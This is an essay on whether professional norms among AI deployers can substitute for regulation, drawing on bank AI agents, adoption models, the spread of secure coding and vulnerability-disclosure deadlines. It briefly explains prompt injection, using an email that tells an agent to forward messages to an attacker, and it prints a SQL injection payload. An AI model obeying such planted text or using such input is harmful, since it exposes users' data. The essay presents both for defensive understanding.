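# Can Norms Among AI Deployers Substitute for Government Regulation?

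## What deployer norms are and what replacing regulation would require

Most debate about governing AI concerns the companies that build AI models and the governments that might regulate them, but far more organisations only use the models. Banks, hospitals, law firms and town councils buy access to an AI system, connect it to their own records and customers, and decide what it may do. They may adopt a safe practice because others in their profession expect it, a platform or large customer demands it, or the law requires it. People in other fields, including software security, have long asked whether professional expectations can substitute for law. The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which use tools to act with limited human direction, for example by running code or sending email.

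Starling Bank, a British bank, began giving its personal customers an agent of this kind in March 2026. According to Starling's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), a customer can say they need £500 for a trip to Paris in July, and the assistant will work out the monthly amount and set up automatic transfers into a separate pot. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) stressed that, unlike this assistant, the bank's earlier AI tools only read data and answered questions. The assistant runs on Gemini, a model built by Google, not Starling.

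Starling still makes most of the safety decisions, which it lists in a notice to customers, *How Starling uses AI*. Customers have to switch the assistant on, and its access to their data ends when the task does. They must confirm certain tasks, such as moving money into a pot, before the assistant carries them out. They can turn the assistant off or talk to a human member of staff at any time. Starling tests its AI features on large data sets before introducing or updating them, and it keeps records of how people use them. The bank also lets the assistant look at more data than a request mentions, because it may need to know, for instance, what type of account the customer holds. Using Gemini does not require any of these choices, so another bank could connect the same model to its accounts, skip the confirmation step and leave access permanently open.

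Developers describe the division of labour similarly. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, breaks an agent into four parts: the model; a harness, which is the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools it can use; and the environment it runs in, which determines the files and systems it can reach. A well-trained model can still go wrong if the harness is carelessly designed or a tool permits too much. One way this happens is prompt injection, in which text hidden in material an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, an email in a customer's inbox might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, but concedes that its defences may fail and asks customers to consider carefully what data and permissions they give the agent.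 Anthropic's *Security model*, a page of technical documentation, tells customers who host the agent's workspace on their own machines that the company does not inspect the software image they run and that they are responsible for limiting network access.

A developer has a commercial interest in saying that customers are partly responsible for safety. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, does not have that interest, but its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, are still accountable for what the agents do. The framework's case studies show how differently deployers use their freedom. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They cannot start work unprompted, and a human reviewer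 has the final say. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

### The terms

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, whether or not it built the model. A developer trains or builds an AI model or system. Starling is a deployer, Google is a developer, and Dayos is both because it runs its IT desk on an agent platform it also builds. European Union law makes a similar distinction, though it calls developers "providers", and it places some duties on deployers too.

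A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, though no law requires it. Some writers use the word more broadly; *Governing AI With Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, for example, counts statutory bans among AI norms. The narrower sense is the useful one for asking what happens without a statute. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow a practice that no law requires. A holdout is an organisation that does not adopt a norm after most of its peers have. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a rule, such as lost reputation, a cancelled contract or a fine.

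A gatekeeper is a private company that can refuse access to those who break its rules. Large American banks took on this role in October 2026, when they were finding personal AI agents from outside companies inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that in many cases customers had given the agents a username and password, against the bank's terms of service. Within a week, four of the biggest banks were turning such agents away, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions but lets customers grant certain data-sharing services a limited, read-only view, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Safety was one of the banks' reasons, but they had also told regulators that agents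 might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would cost the banks money. A gatekeeper can enforce rules that no professional body could, but it will tend to pick rules that serve its own interests.

A legal backstop is a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if the voluntary rule fails. Starling encountered one in October 2024, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £29 million for weak controls against money laundering and failures in sanctions screening, according to The Next Web's report on the assistant. The fine was unrelated to AI, but it makes Starling's caution harder to interpret. The opt-in and the confirmation step might reflect what bankers expect of one another or a regulated firm's wish to avoid further trouble. Most of the evidence on voluntary rules is ambiguous in this way, because few deployers operate where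 no law could apply to them.

### When a deployer adopts a practice

A deployer weighing a costly safety practice faces a comparison that fits in one line:

B + pS ≥ c

The practice costs c and brings the deployer a benefit B. The chance that somebody notices a breach is p, and S is what the deployer then loses, which can be a fine, a client or public reputation through bad press. The expected sanction is pS, so the deployer adopts the practice when B + pS ≥ c.

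Suppose a bank is considering a confirmation step before every payment its agent makes. The step costs 100 a year in engineering work and customer annoyance, and saves 30 in refunds and complaints. If the bank skips the step and someone notices, it loses 500. With a 10% chance of being noticed, the step's expected benefit is 30 + 50 = 80, which is less than 100, so the bank doesn't adopt it. With a 20% chance, the benefit is 30 + 100 = 130, so the bank does. The decision changes when the chance of being noticed, p, reaches (100 − 30) / 500, or 14%.

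| Cost c | Own benefit B | Chance of notice p | Loss if noticed S | B + pS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10% | 500 | 80 | declines |
| 100 | 30 | 20% | 500 | 130 | adopts |
| 100 | 30 | 2% | 5,000 | 130 | adopts |
| 200 | 30 | 20% | 500 | 130 | declines |

A 2% chance of being noticed with a loss of 5,000 deters a breach as much as a 20% chance with a loss of 500. A regulator with heavy fines can therefore deter breaches with rare inspections. Peers usually cannot inflict a loss of that size, so a norm depends much more on breaches being easy to see. In the bottom row, a bank that adopted the practice at a cost of 100 would drop it at 200, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

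Deployers know less than the inequality implies. A bank isn't given the value of p, and S can be just as unclear. Albu reported that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI system authorises. A start-up with less to lose might respond to the same uncertainty by treating S as zero. People also follow rules because they think them right, and B includes that motive, along with staff pride and the ease of recruiting good staff. A deployer whose B exceeds c needs no sanction, so much of what looks like a successful norm may be firms doing what was in their interest anyway.

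B leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to take over a company's email agent, which then sends false invoices to strangers. The strangers lose money, but they are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere, and the company's accounts do not record the loss. Suppose the expected harm to them is 400 a year, and a safeguard costing 100 would prevent it. Counting everybody, the safeguard is worth 430. If the chance of notice is 10% and the loss is 500, it is still worth only 80 to the company, which is less than it costs, so the company declines. The harm to strangers can influence the decision only through pS, for instance if the victims trace the invoices back and sue, or if a newspaper reports their story. Liability law serves largely to make that happen. Without it, a norm has to rely on members of a profession caring about people who have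 no power over them.

### How adoption spreads, and how it stalls

The numbers above are held fixed, but in practice they depend on what other deployers do. If hardly any banks ask for confirmation before a payment, nobody criticizes a bank that doesn't. Once nine in ten ask, a bank that doesn't looks negligent, and both p and S rise. The cost may also fall, because suppliers begin to sell the feature ready-made. The practice therefore becomes worthwhile for each deployer once a certain share of its peers have adopted it.

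The sociologist Mark Granovetter called that level a threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) applies the idea to any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already chosen. Its main example is a riot, though it also lists strikes, voting and the spread of innovations. Suppose 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person has started, the next has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has dropped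 from 100 to one.

In the general model, r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. He found that as the standard deviation increases towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, and just past that point it jumps to nearly 100. Chance also matters, because if each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, about half of all crowds will produce one rioter or none.

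If the threshold model of riots also applies to AI deployers, a norm's spread may not show how much deployers care about it. Two groups with almost identical attitudes can end up at opposite extremes, so a safety practice may spread through one industry and stall in another even if people in both care about it almost equally. The stalled norm might have needed only one more early adopter, perhaps a public body willing to go second. The model also allows for holdouts, who have a threshold of 100% and will not join under any circumstances.

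Real groups are probably less fragile than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes cascades less sensitive to small differences in who belongs to the group. For example, a deployer that adopts a practice a little early because it has hired a new head of security can keep a cascade going that would otherwise have stopped. Deployers also abandon practices, which the simplest version of the model assumes never happens. Each departure lowers the number of adopters that others based their decision on, so adoption can unravel in the same way it spread.

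### Who pays for the punishing

Both p and S depend on somebody noticing a breach and responding to it. Suppose that 50 firms share a reputation, that one of them breaches a norm, and that exposing it would save the group 100 in reputational damage. The firm that complains loses 20 to legal fees and ill will but gains only 2, its share of the saving, so each firm would prefer that another one complain.

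The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined this problem in 1986 with a computer model. Simulated players could break a rule, and players who saw them do it could punish them, but punishing lowered the punisher's own score. Strategies that scored well became more common. The chance to punish was not enough to establish the norm reliably, because players could avoid the penalty by leaving the punishing to others. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a second norm under which players also punish those who let a violation pass. *The evolution of metanorms* later replicated and extended the model. It broadly confirmed his results, but not his speculation that the sanctions at the two levels had to be linked.

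Under a metanorm, members of a profession must notice breaches and also notice when a colleague has seen one and kept quiet, which is harder. Deployers of AI agents have few opportunities to do either, since one bank cannot normally see what permissions another has given its agent. Gatekeepers don't need a metanorm when enforcement serves their own interests, as it did when the American banks shut out agents that might have cost them deposits. A regulator doesn't need one either, because it pays inspectors a salary whether or not they would gain from pursuing a particular case. Professional bodies can do something similar with members' fees, as long as the members they discipline do not simply leave.

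### What would count as replacement

Some authors expect norms to replace some law, and others expect them only to supplement it. An essay published on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation, argues that informal guidelines can complement formal rules and sometimes replace them. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* gives professional norms a limited role and calls them insufficient on their own. These positions are closer than they sound, because the essay mainly opposes new rules written in advance and still relies on consumer-protection agencies, product recalls and the courts.

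Four tests make the disagreement easier to settle case by case.

1. Does the norm reach holdouts? The deployers that join early are often those for whom the practice nearly paid for itself. A high adoption rate says little about the firm with no reputation to protect, and that firm may be the one doing the damage.

2. Can outsiders see violations? Anyone who uses a banking app can tell whether it asks for confirmation. Hardly anyone can tell whether the agent behind it holds a key that would let it empty the account. Where breaches stay hidden, p is close to zero and the size of S hardly matters.

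3. Does the norm survive when compliance becomes expensive? Many practices are cheap when firms first promise them. The informative moment comes later, when a competitor launches a faster product without the safeguard and c doubles.

4. Does it protect people outside the profession? Members of a profession may enforce rules that protect one another, or their paying clients, and still neglect the stranger with the false invoice.

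Norms should be compared with law as it operates, including statutes that nobody enforces and regulators who act years late. Starling, for example, was fined in 2024 for failures that began in 2017. A norm can therefore have gaps and still do as well as the available law. But if holdouts complied only because an app store threatened to remove them or a minister threatened a bill, the norm shares the credit with whoever made the threat. Without that threat, the norm might have been followed only by the firms that were willing from the start.

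## How secure coding spread among programmers

SQL injection is one of the oldest ways to break into a website, and programmers have had an easy, reliable defence against it for more than 25 years. For most of that time no law mentioned the defence. It spread through advice, employers' orders, better tools and contracts, so its history gives some idea of what each of these can do.

Websites usually keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets customers look up their orders by typing in an email address. A careless programmer joins the address to the rest of the command:

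```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
```

If Ana types her address, the database returns Ana's orders. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the space meant for the address, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's orders. The defence is a parameterised query:

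```
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", email)
```

Here the program sends the command and the address separately. The database treats the address purely as a value, so the attacker's text only makes it look for a customer with a very odd email address. The safe version takes no more typing than the unsafe one. It has gaps, because the question mark cannot stand for the name of a column, and a page that lets visitors choose how to sort a list needs a different check. (Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between instructions and data.)

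The security researcher Jeff Forristal publicly described SQL injection in 1998. In 2023 a criminal group, Cl0p, still used it to attack MOVEit, a file-transfer product used by companies. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI responded with a joint warning. In its *Secure by Design Alert*, CISA complained that software makers were still shipping products with the flaw after two decades of documentation and effective fixes.

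### Lists, memos and training

OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists, published its first Top 10 list of web application risks in 2003. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the list began as an awareness document. OWASP issues a new edition every three or four years. The list is voluntary, and OWASP cannot punish anyone who ignores it. Much of its influence comes from its short length. A customer can ask a supplier whether its product has any Top 10 flaws, and companies that sell security tests can use the list as their standard for passing.

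Microsoft ordered its programmers to make their code more secure. In January 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through its products, Bill Gates sent all staff a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. The Windows team stopped work on new features for about two months while thousands of programmers took security training and reviewed old code. In 2004 the company began requiring most of its products to go through a process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to work out how an attacker might misuse a design, avoid a list of banned functions, run code-checking tools and pass a final security review before release.

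Inside Microsoft, this process was closer to regulation than to a norm, since managers could hold back a product that had not passed. Microsoft also published the process and in 2007 helped found SAFECode, an industry body that promotes similar practices, but it could not make other software makers follow its example.

Advice and training cannot prevent every lapse, and in a large application even rare lapses add up. Suppose an application contains 500 database queries and a well-trained programmer remembers the rule for writing them safely 99% of the time. The chance that all 500 are safe is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If the programmer remembers 99.9% of the time, the chance is still only 61%. Because an attacker needs just one unsafe query, applications can remain vulnerable even when nearly all programmers believe in the rule and almost always follow it.

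### Making the safe query the easy one

The web frameworks that became popular in the mid-2000s, such as Ruby on Rails and Django, removed most of those 500 decisions. A framework is ready-made code on which programmers build a site. In Django, a programmer can get Ana's orders by writing something like `Order.objects.filter(email=email)`, which the framework turns into a parameterised query. This protects programmers who have never heard of SQL injection, because joining strings instead takes extra work. Frameworks later added a similar default against cross-site scripting, in which text that an attacker submits to a site runs as code in another visitor's browser.

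The maintainers of PHP, a language behind a large share of websites, went further. PHP's original functions for working with the popular MySQL database did not support parameterised queries. The maintainers introduced replacements that did, warned programmers against using the old functions, and removed them in version 7 in 2015. Sites that still depended on the old functions had to rewrite that code before moving to the new version. Even so, programmers can still build queries by joining strings when they use the replacements, and some do.

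A safe default cuts the cost c in the inequality B + pS ≥ c to roughly zero, so it hardly matters whether anybody would notice a breach (p) or what the culprit would lose (S). Defaults therefore reach the holdouts that advice misses, provided they use modern tools. In a related example, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) reports that the increased use of standard frameworks appears to be reducing failures in login systems. This is OWASP's interpretation of its data, and it did not compare sites with and without the frameworks.

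### Card networks write the list into contracts

Contracts pushed businesses that take card payments toward secure coding. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks jointly issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A shop's contract with its bank requires it to follow the standard, and the bank's contract with the networks requires the bank to insist on this. Early versions required businesses to build web applications according to guidelines written by OWASP's volunteers, and listed SQL injection among the flaws to prevent. A business that breaks the rules risks penalties passed down from the networks and, in the worst case, losing the ability to accept cards.

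Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, illustrates the strengths and limits of this arrangement. Assessors found Heartland compliant in 2008. That same year, attackers who had entered through a SQL injection flaw were collecting card numbers, about 130 million of them according to prosecutors. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies until it passed a new assessment, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. The loss S was large, but p was low until after the theft because the yearly assessment had not found the problem.

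The card networks control who can accept card payments, and they enforce their security standard because their member banks bear much of the cost of card fraud. Their interest is limited to that fraud, and the standard covers only systems that handle card data, so it does little for a patient whose clinic leaks medical records. It is also hard to say how many injection flaws the standard prevented, because businesses were adopting frameworks and buying security scanners in the same years.

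Government was also involved early on. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the clothing company Guess, whose website had let a visitor read customers' card numbers by SQL injection. The Commission argued that the attack was well known and that Guess had promised customers their data was secure. No statute required Guess to use parameterised queries, but the profession's common knowledge helped the Commission show that the company had been careless. Nevada went further in 2009 and wrote the payment card standard into state law. Companies that appeared to be following a voluntary practice in those years were therefore under at least weak legal pressure.

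### What the counts show

OWASP's 2025 list draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, contributed mostly by security companies. OWASP measures the share of applications with at least one instance of each type of flaw, so an application with 4,000 injection flaws counts the same as one with four. Injection fell from third in 2021 to fifth because two other categories moved past it. Cryptographic failures and insecure design, ranked just above and just below injection, also dropped two places, so the lower rank doesn't necessarily show progress. The injection category includes both cross-site scripting, which OWASP describes as frequent but less damaging, and SQL injection, which it considers infrequent but very damaging.

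Another ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), places SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software flaws, based this edition on 39,080 published reports of individual vulnerabilities. Reports of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). But the total number of reports also rose, and the organisations that publish them identified the underlying weakness in 67% of cases, up from 53%. MITRE's findings are compatible with OWASP's, because SQL injection can be uncommon in the average application while the world's many old and neglected applications still account for thousands of cases.

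*2026 State of Software Security* (2026), from Veracode, which sells security scanning, covers 1.6 million applications that passed through the company's platform. Some 78% had at least one flaw, down from 80% a year before, and half had a flaw from the OWASP Top 10, up from 48%. The sample includes only organisations that already test their software for security, so it probably misses the true holdouts. Even so, 82% of these organisations had left known flaws unfixed for more than a year.

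### The same programmers in a safer language

None of those counts can separate the effect of professional attitudes from that of tools, because both changed together. Google's Android operating system comes closer to a fair test. For decades programmers wrote operating systems in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to ensure that a program reads and writes only the memory it should. Mistakes in handling memory, known as memory-safety flaws, can let an attacker take over a device. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these flaws, chiefly because their compilers reject the faulty code. Google began writing new parts of Android in safer languages and left most of the old code in place.

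Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of programmers. Medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely to need undoing after they entered the codebase, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. He also reports that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line. The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, caught before release, in about 5 million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 flaws per million lines of C and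 C++. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code had ten flaws, its rate would still be about 500 times lower than that of C and C++.

Many of the same people at Google write both languages, so differences in conscience or training can hardly explain the gap, and most of it comes from the language itself. Programmers' culture mattered earlier, because volunteers built much of Rust, Django and PHP, and nobody had ordered them to make those tools safe. A few people who cared about security chose defaults that now protect software users even when the programmers who wrote the software don't care about it. For the practices in this section, this is the best-supported way a norm has produced results, and it required very little agreement among programmers at large.

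### Code written by AI

AI now writes about half of all new code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). This code usually works but is often insecure. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 coding tasks in four programming languages. In each task, a model could introduce one of four kinds of security flaw, and the instructions do not mention security. On average, models wrote secure code in 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in the first report in 2025.

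The results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tasks but cross-site scripting in only 15%. Veracode suggests that models learn some defences as repeatable patterns, while others depend on following a user's input through the whole application. If so, models learned the parameterised query from the programmers who made it routine. The best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68% overall, and stronger models have come out since. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the company tested models without the tools and human review that a workplace might add.

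Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six AI agents a harder test. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, mostly chosen for difficulty, removed the code around each one and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. They set each problem at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of a project, which made 450 tasks. They then used hidden tests to attack the rewritten code. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. For SQL injection, which made up eight of the 150 problems, the rate across all six agents was 19.4%. The choice of problems is much of the reason the scores were low. The original code was vulnerable in every case, so the original programmers would have scored zero on security.

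In one of these tasks, the agents had to write code that attaches a storage drive by running a system command. Four of the six passed the parts of the command as a list, which works much like a parameterised query. The other two joined the parts into one string, which let an attacker add commands. All six versions passed the same functional tests, so a customer trying them would have noticed no difference.

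Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by about 16 percentage points for two others, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three of these gains are large for one added sentence, though most solutions were still not both working and secure.

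The security of surrounding code also affects what coding agents write. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each pair had the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. The agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure projects, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents about existing bugs reduced the gap but did not close it. When asked to review their flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain the result. The agents followed the code around them, much as people follow their colleagues, so an organisation with a secure codebase will tend to get safer code from the same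 agent.

It is less clear whether AI writes worse code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that most security tests of AI code include no human-written version of the same task for comparison. Flaws also appear to be less common in everyday code than in tests built around security problems. Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that programmers had credited to AI tools and found a detectable flaw in 12.1%, with the highest rates in Python, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). Many ordinary files involve no security decisions, and scanners miss some flaws.

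### The US government as persuader and customer

In May 2024 CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary commitment for software makers. It announced 68 signatories at the start, and by July 2026 there were 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Companies promised to work towards seven goals within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists the goals, which include removing default passwords, expanding the use of two-factor login and eliminating whole categories of vulnerability, of which SQL injection is an obvious candidate.

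Signing the pledge commits a company to little. CISA lets each signatory decide how to meet a goal and show progress, so a company may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. The pledge is not legally binding, and the agency has little recourse if a company picks only the goals it likes, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* observed. The evidence of results comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, which CISA collects on its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the effort, told The Record in *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that it had exceeded expectations after six months. There seems to be no published comparison between signatories and similar companies that did not sign.

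Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security*, a summary of Veracode's data from that year, credits the wider Secure by Design initiative with helping more applications pass the OWASP Top 10. The timing makes this doubtful, because pass rates had been improving for about a decade, CISA started the initiative only in 2023, and the following year's figures were slightly worse.

The government had more leverage as a customer. After a 2021 executive order, the White House budget office told federal agencies in September 2022 to have software suppliers sign a statement that they followed a set of secure development practices. The government approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Companies risked prosecution if they knowingly signed a false form and could lose federal customers if they refused to sign. Secure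 development had been a professional expectation, and the form made it a condition of selling to federal agencies. The card networks had imposed a similar condition on shops.

On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement in a memorandum, calling the process unproven and burdensome, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, which would have made the requirement harder to abandon, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts.

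The standard form had existed for less than two years, and no measured improvement in suppliers' software can be traced to it. People also disagree about how burdensome it was. Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's mandatory process and now runs the industry body SAFECode, wrote that SAFECode had not found the requirement especially burdensome. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. If he is right, the form added little work for careful suppliers and changed little about what they did. It would have mattered most for suppliers without such a programme, and whether they now face any security demands depends on which federal agency they sell to.

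## How disclosure deadlines came to bind software makers

Even careful software makers ship flaws, and outsiders often find them first. The maker may then prefer to keep quiet and delay the repair, or never make it. Since about 2000, security researchers have responded with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the maker and publish it after it is fixed or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, sharing it with everyone who has to act, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that began with US government funding in 1988, so government was always involved to some degree. But for most of this history no law set deadlines for software makers to repair flaws, and even Microsoft and Apple came to work to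 deadlines that outsiders set.

### From open mailing lists to a fixed date

In the 1990s a researcher who reported a flaw often got no reply. CERT/CC passed reports on to makers but set no date for publishing them, and critics complained that flaws went unrepaired for months. On Bugtraq, an email list founded in 1993, people posted the details publicly, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that only embarrassment made companies act, and that administrators who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the faulty feature. Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre replied in 2001 that such posts had helped criminals write worms, including Code Red.

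By 2000 researchers had begun to compromise. That year the security researcher Jeff Forristal published a policy that gave a maker five working days to answer a researcher's first email. Researchers would withhold the flaw while the maker kept in touch, and could publish it if the maker stopped responding. That October CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws after 45 days, patched or not. Other organisations chose different periods. When Google reviewed the practice in February 2015, Yahoo allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed 120.

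Companies also began to pay for reports. Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty in 1995, Google started one in 2010 and Microsoft followed in 2013. A bounty rewards a researcher for reporting privately, but the terms often let the company decide whether and when the researcher may publish. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization issued a standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147. It includes guidance on giving researchers somewhere to send reports and on publishing advice to users, but it leaves the deadline to the parties.

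Google set up Project Zero in 2014. The team looks for serious flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, and it gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

### One report, step by step

The rules changed several times. Willis, a manager on the team, set out the 2020 version that January, and it is the easiest to follow. Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious document can take over any computer running a popular PDF reader.

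1. On 1 March the researcher sends the maker a private report, with a small file that triggers the flaw. The 90 days run out on 30 May.
2. The maker reproduces the problem, then writes and tests a repair. If it ships the repair on 10 April, Project Zero still waits until 30 May to publish the details, so users have seven weeks to update.
3. If the maker is running late, it can ask for up to 14 more days, provided it expects to finish by 13 June. Project Zero then publishes on the day the repair comes out.
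4. If the maker does neither, Project Zero's bug tracker opens the report to the public on 30 May. Nobody has to decide that the maker deserves it.

Publication hurts the maker because its customers become easier to attack, journalists write about it and its engineers have to drop other work. In the inequality B + pS ≥ c, the deadline raises p, the chance of a sanction, almost to one. Suppose a repair costs the maker 100 and is worth 30 to it. If there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes the flaw, the loss from exposure must be at least 700 for the repair to be worthwhile. If exposure is certain, the loss need only be 70.

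The deadline also makes it easy to punish offenders, which was hard in Axelrod's model. Publishing a finished report takes a researcher little effort and usually brings credit from other researchers, so there is no need for a further norm against letting offenders off. The threat depends on the researcher keeping to the date, but Willis counted only two exceptions in five years.

In January 2015, Microsoft asked Google to delay publishing a Windows flaw until the 13th, when a repair was scheduled, but Google published on the 11th, when the 90 days were up. Microsoft complained that customers could suffer for the sake of two days. The complaint had some merit, since a deadline works partly by putting the maker's customers at risk, and they never agreed to it. Google introduced the 14-day grace period the following month. It defended deadlines in general by arguing that advanced attackers often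 already know about a flaw when a researcher finds it. Willis reported that the team regularly came across such cases. The harm from publication therefore depends largely on who already knows about the flaw, which neither the maker nor the researcher can usually find out.

### What the repair times show

Google reported that by February 2015 makers had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 bugs reported and fixed after 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days. The 95% figure overstates how fast makers were, because it leaves out bugs that had not yet been fixed, such as any reported in October that needed six months to repair. Willis put the share fixed within 90 days at 97.7% for 2019 and recalled that some repairs had taken more than six months when the team started.

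Schoen, also of Project Zero, published a fuller count in 2022. Of the 376 bugs the team reported from 2019 to 2021 under the 90-day deadline, makers had fixed 351, or 93.4%. They had declined to fix 14, and 11 remained open. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The yearly figures begin in 2019, at 67 days, and fall to 54 in 2020.

Much of the later improvement is based on a small number of bugs. Apple's average time to fix a bug fell from 71 days to 64 between 2019 and 2021 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's rose from 49 to 53. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Project Zero reported only 14 fixed bugs for that group in 2021, and Schoen warned that its researchers may simply have looked at different products.

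Nearly two-thirds of the 376 reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams and reputations to protect. The figures are therefore weak evidence about small firms with no one assigned to read reports, or about makers of connected devices, many of which had no disclosure policy before laws such as the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Schoen also acknowledged that Project Zero's reports may get faster treatment than other people's, because makers trust the team and know it will publish. If engineers handle those reports first, others may wait longer. Repair times may also have been falling anyway, as companies learned to send updates over the internet.

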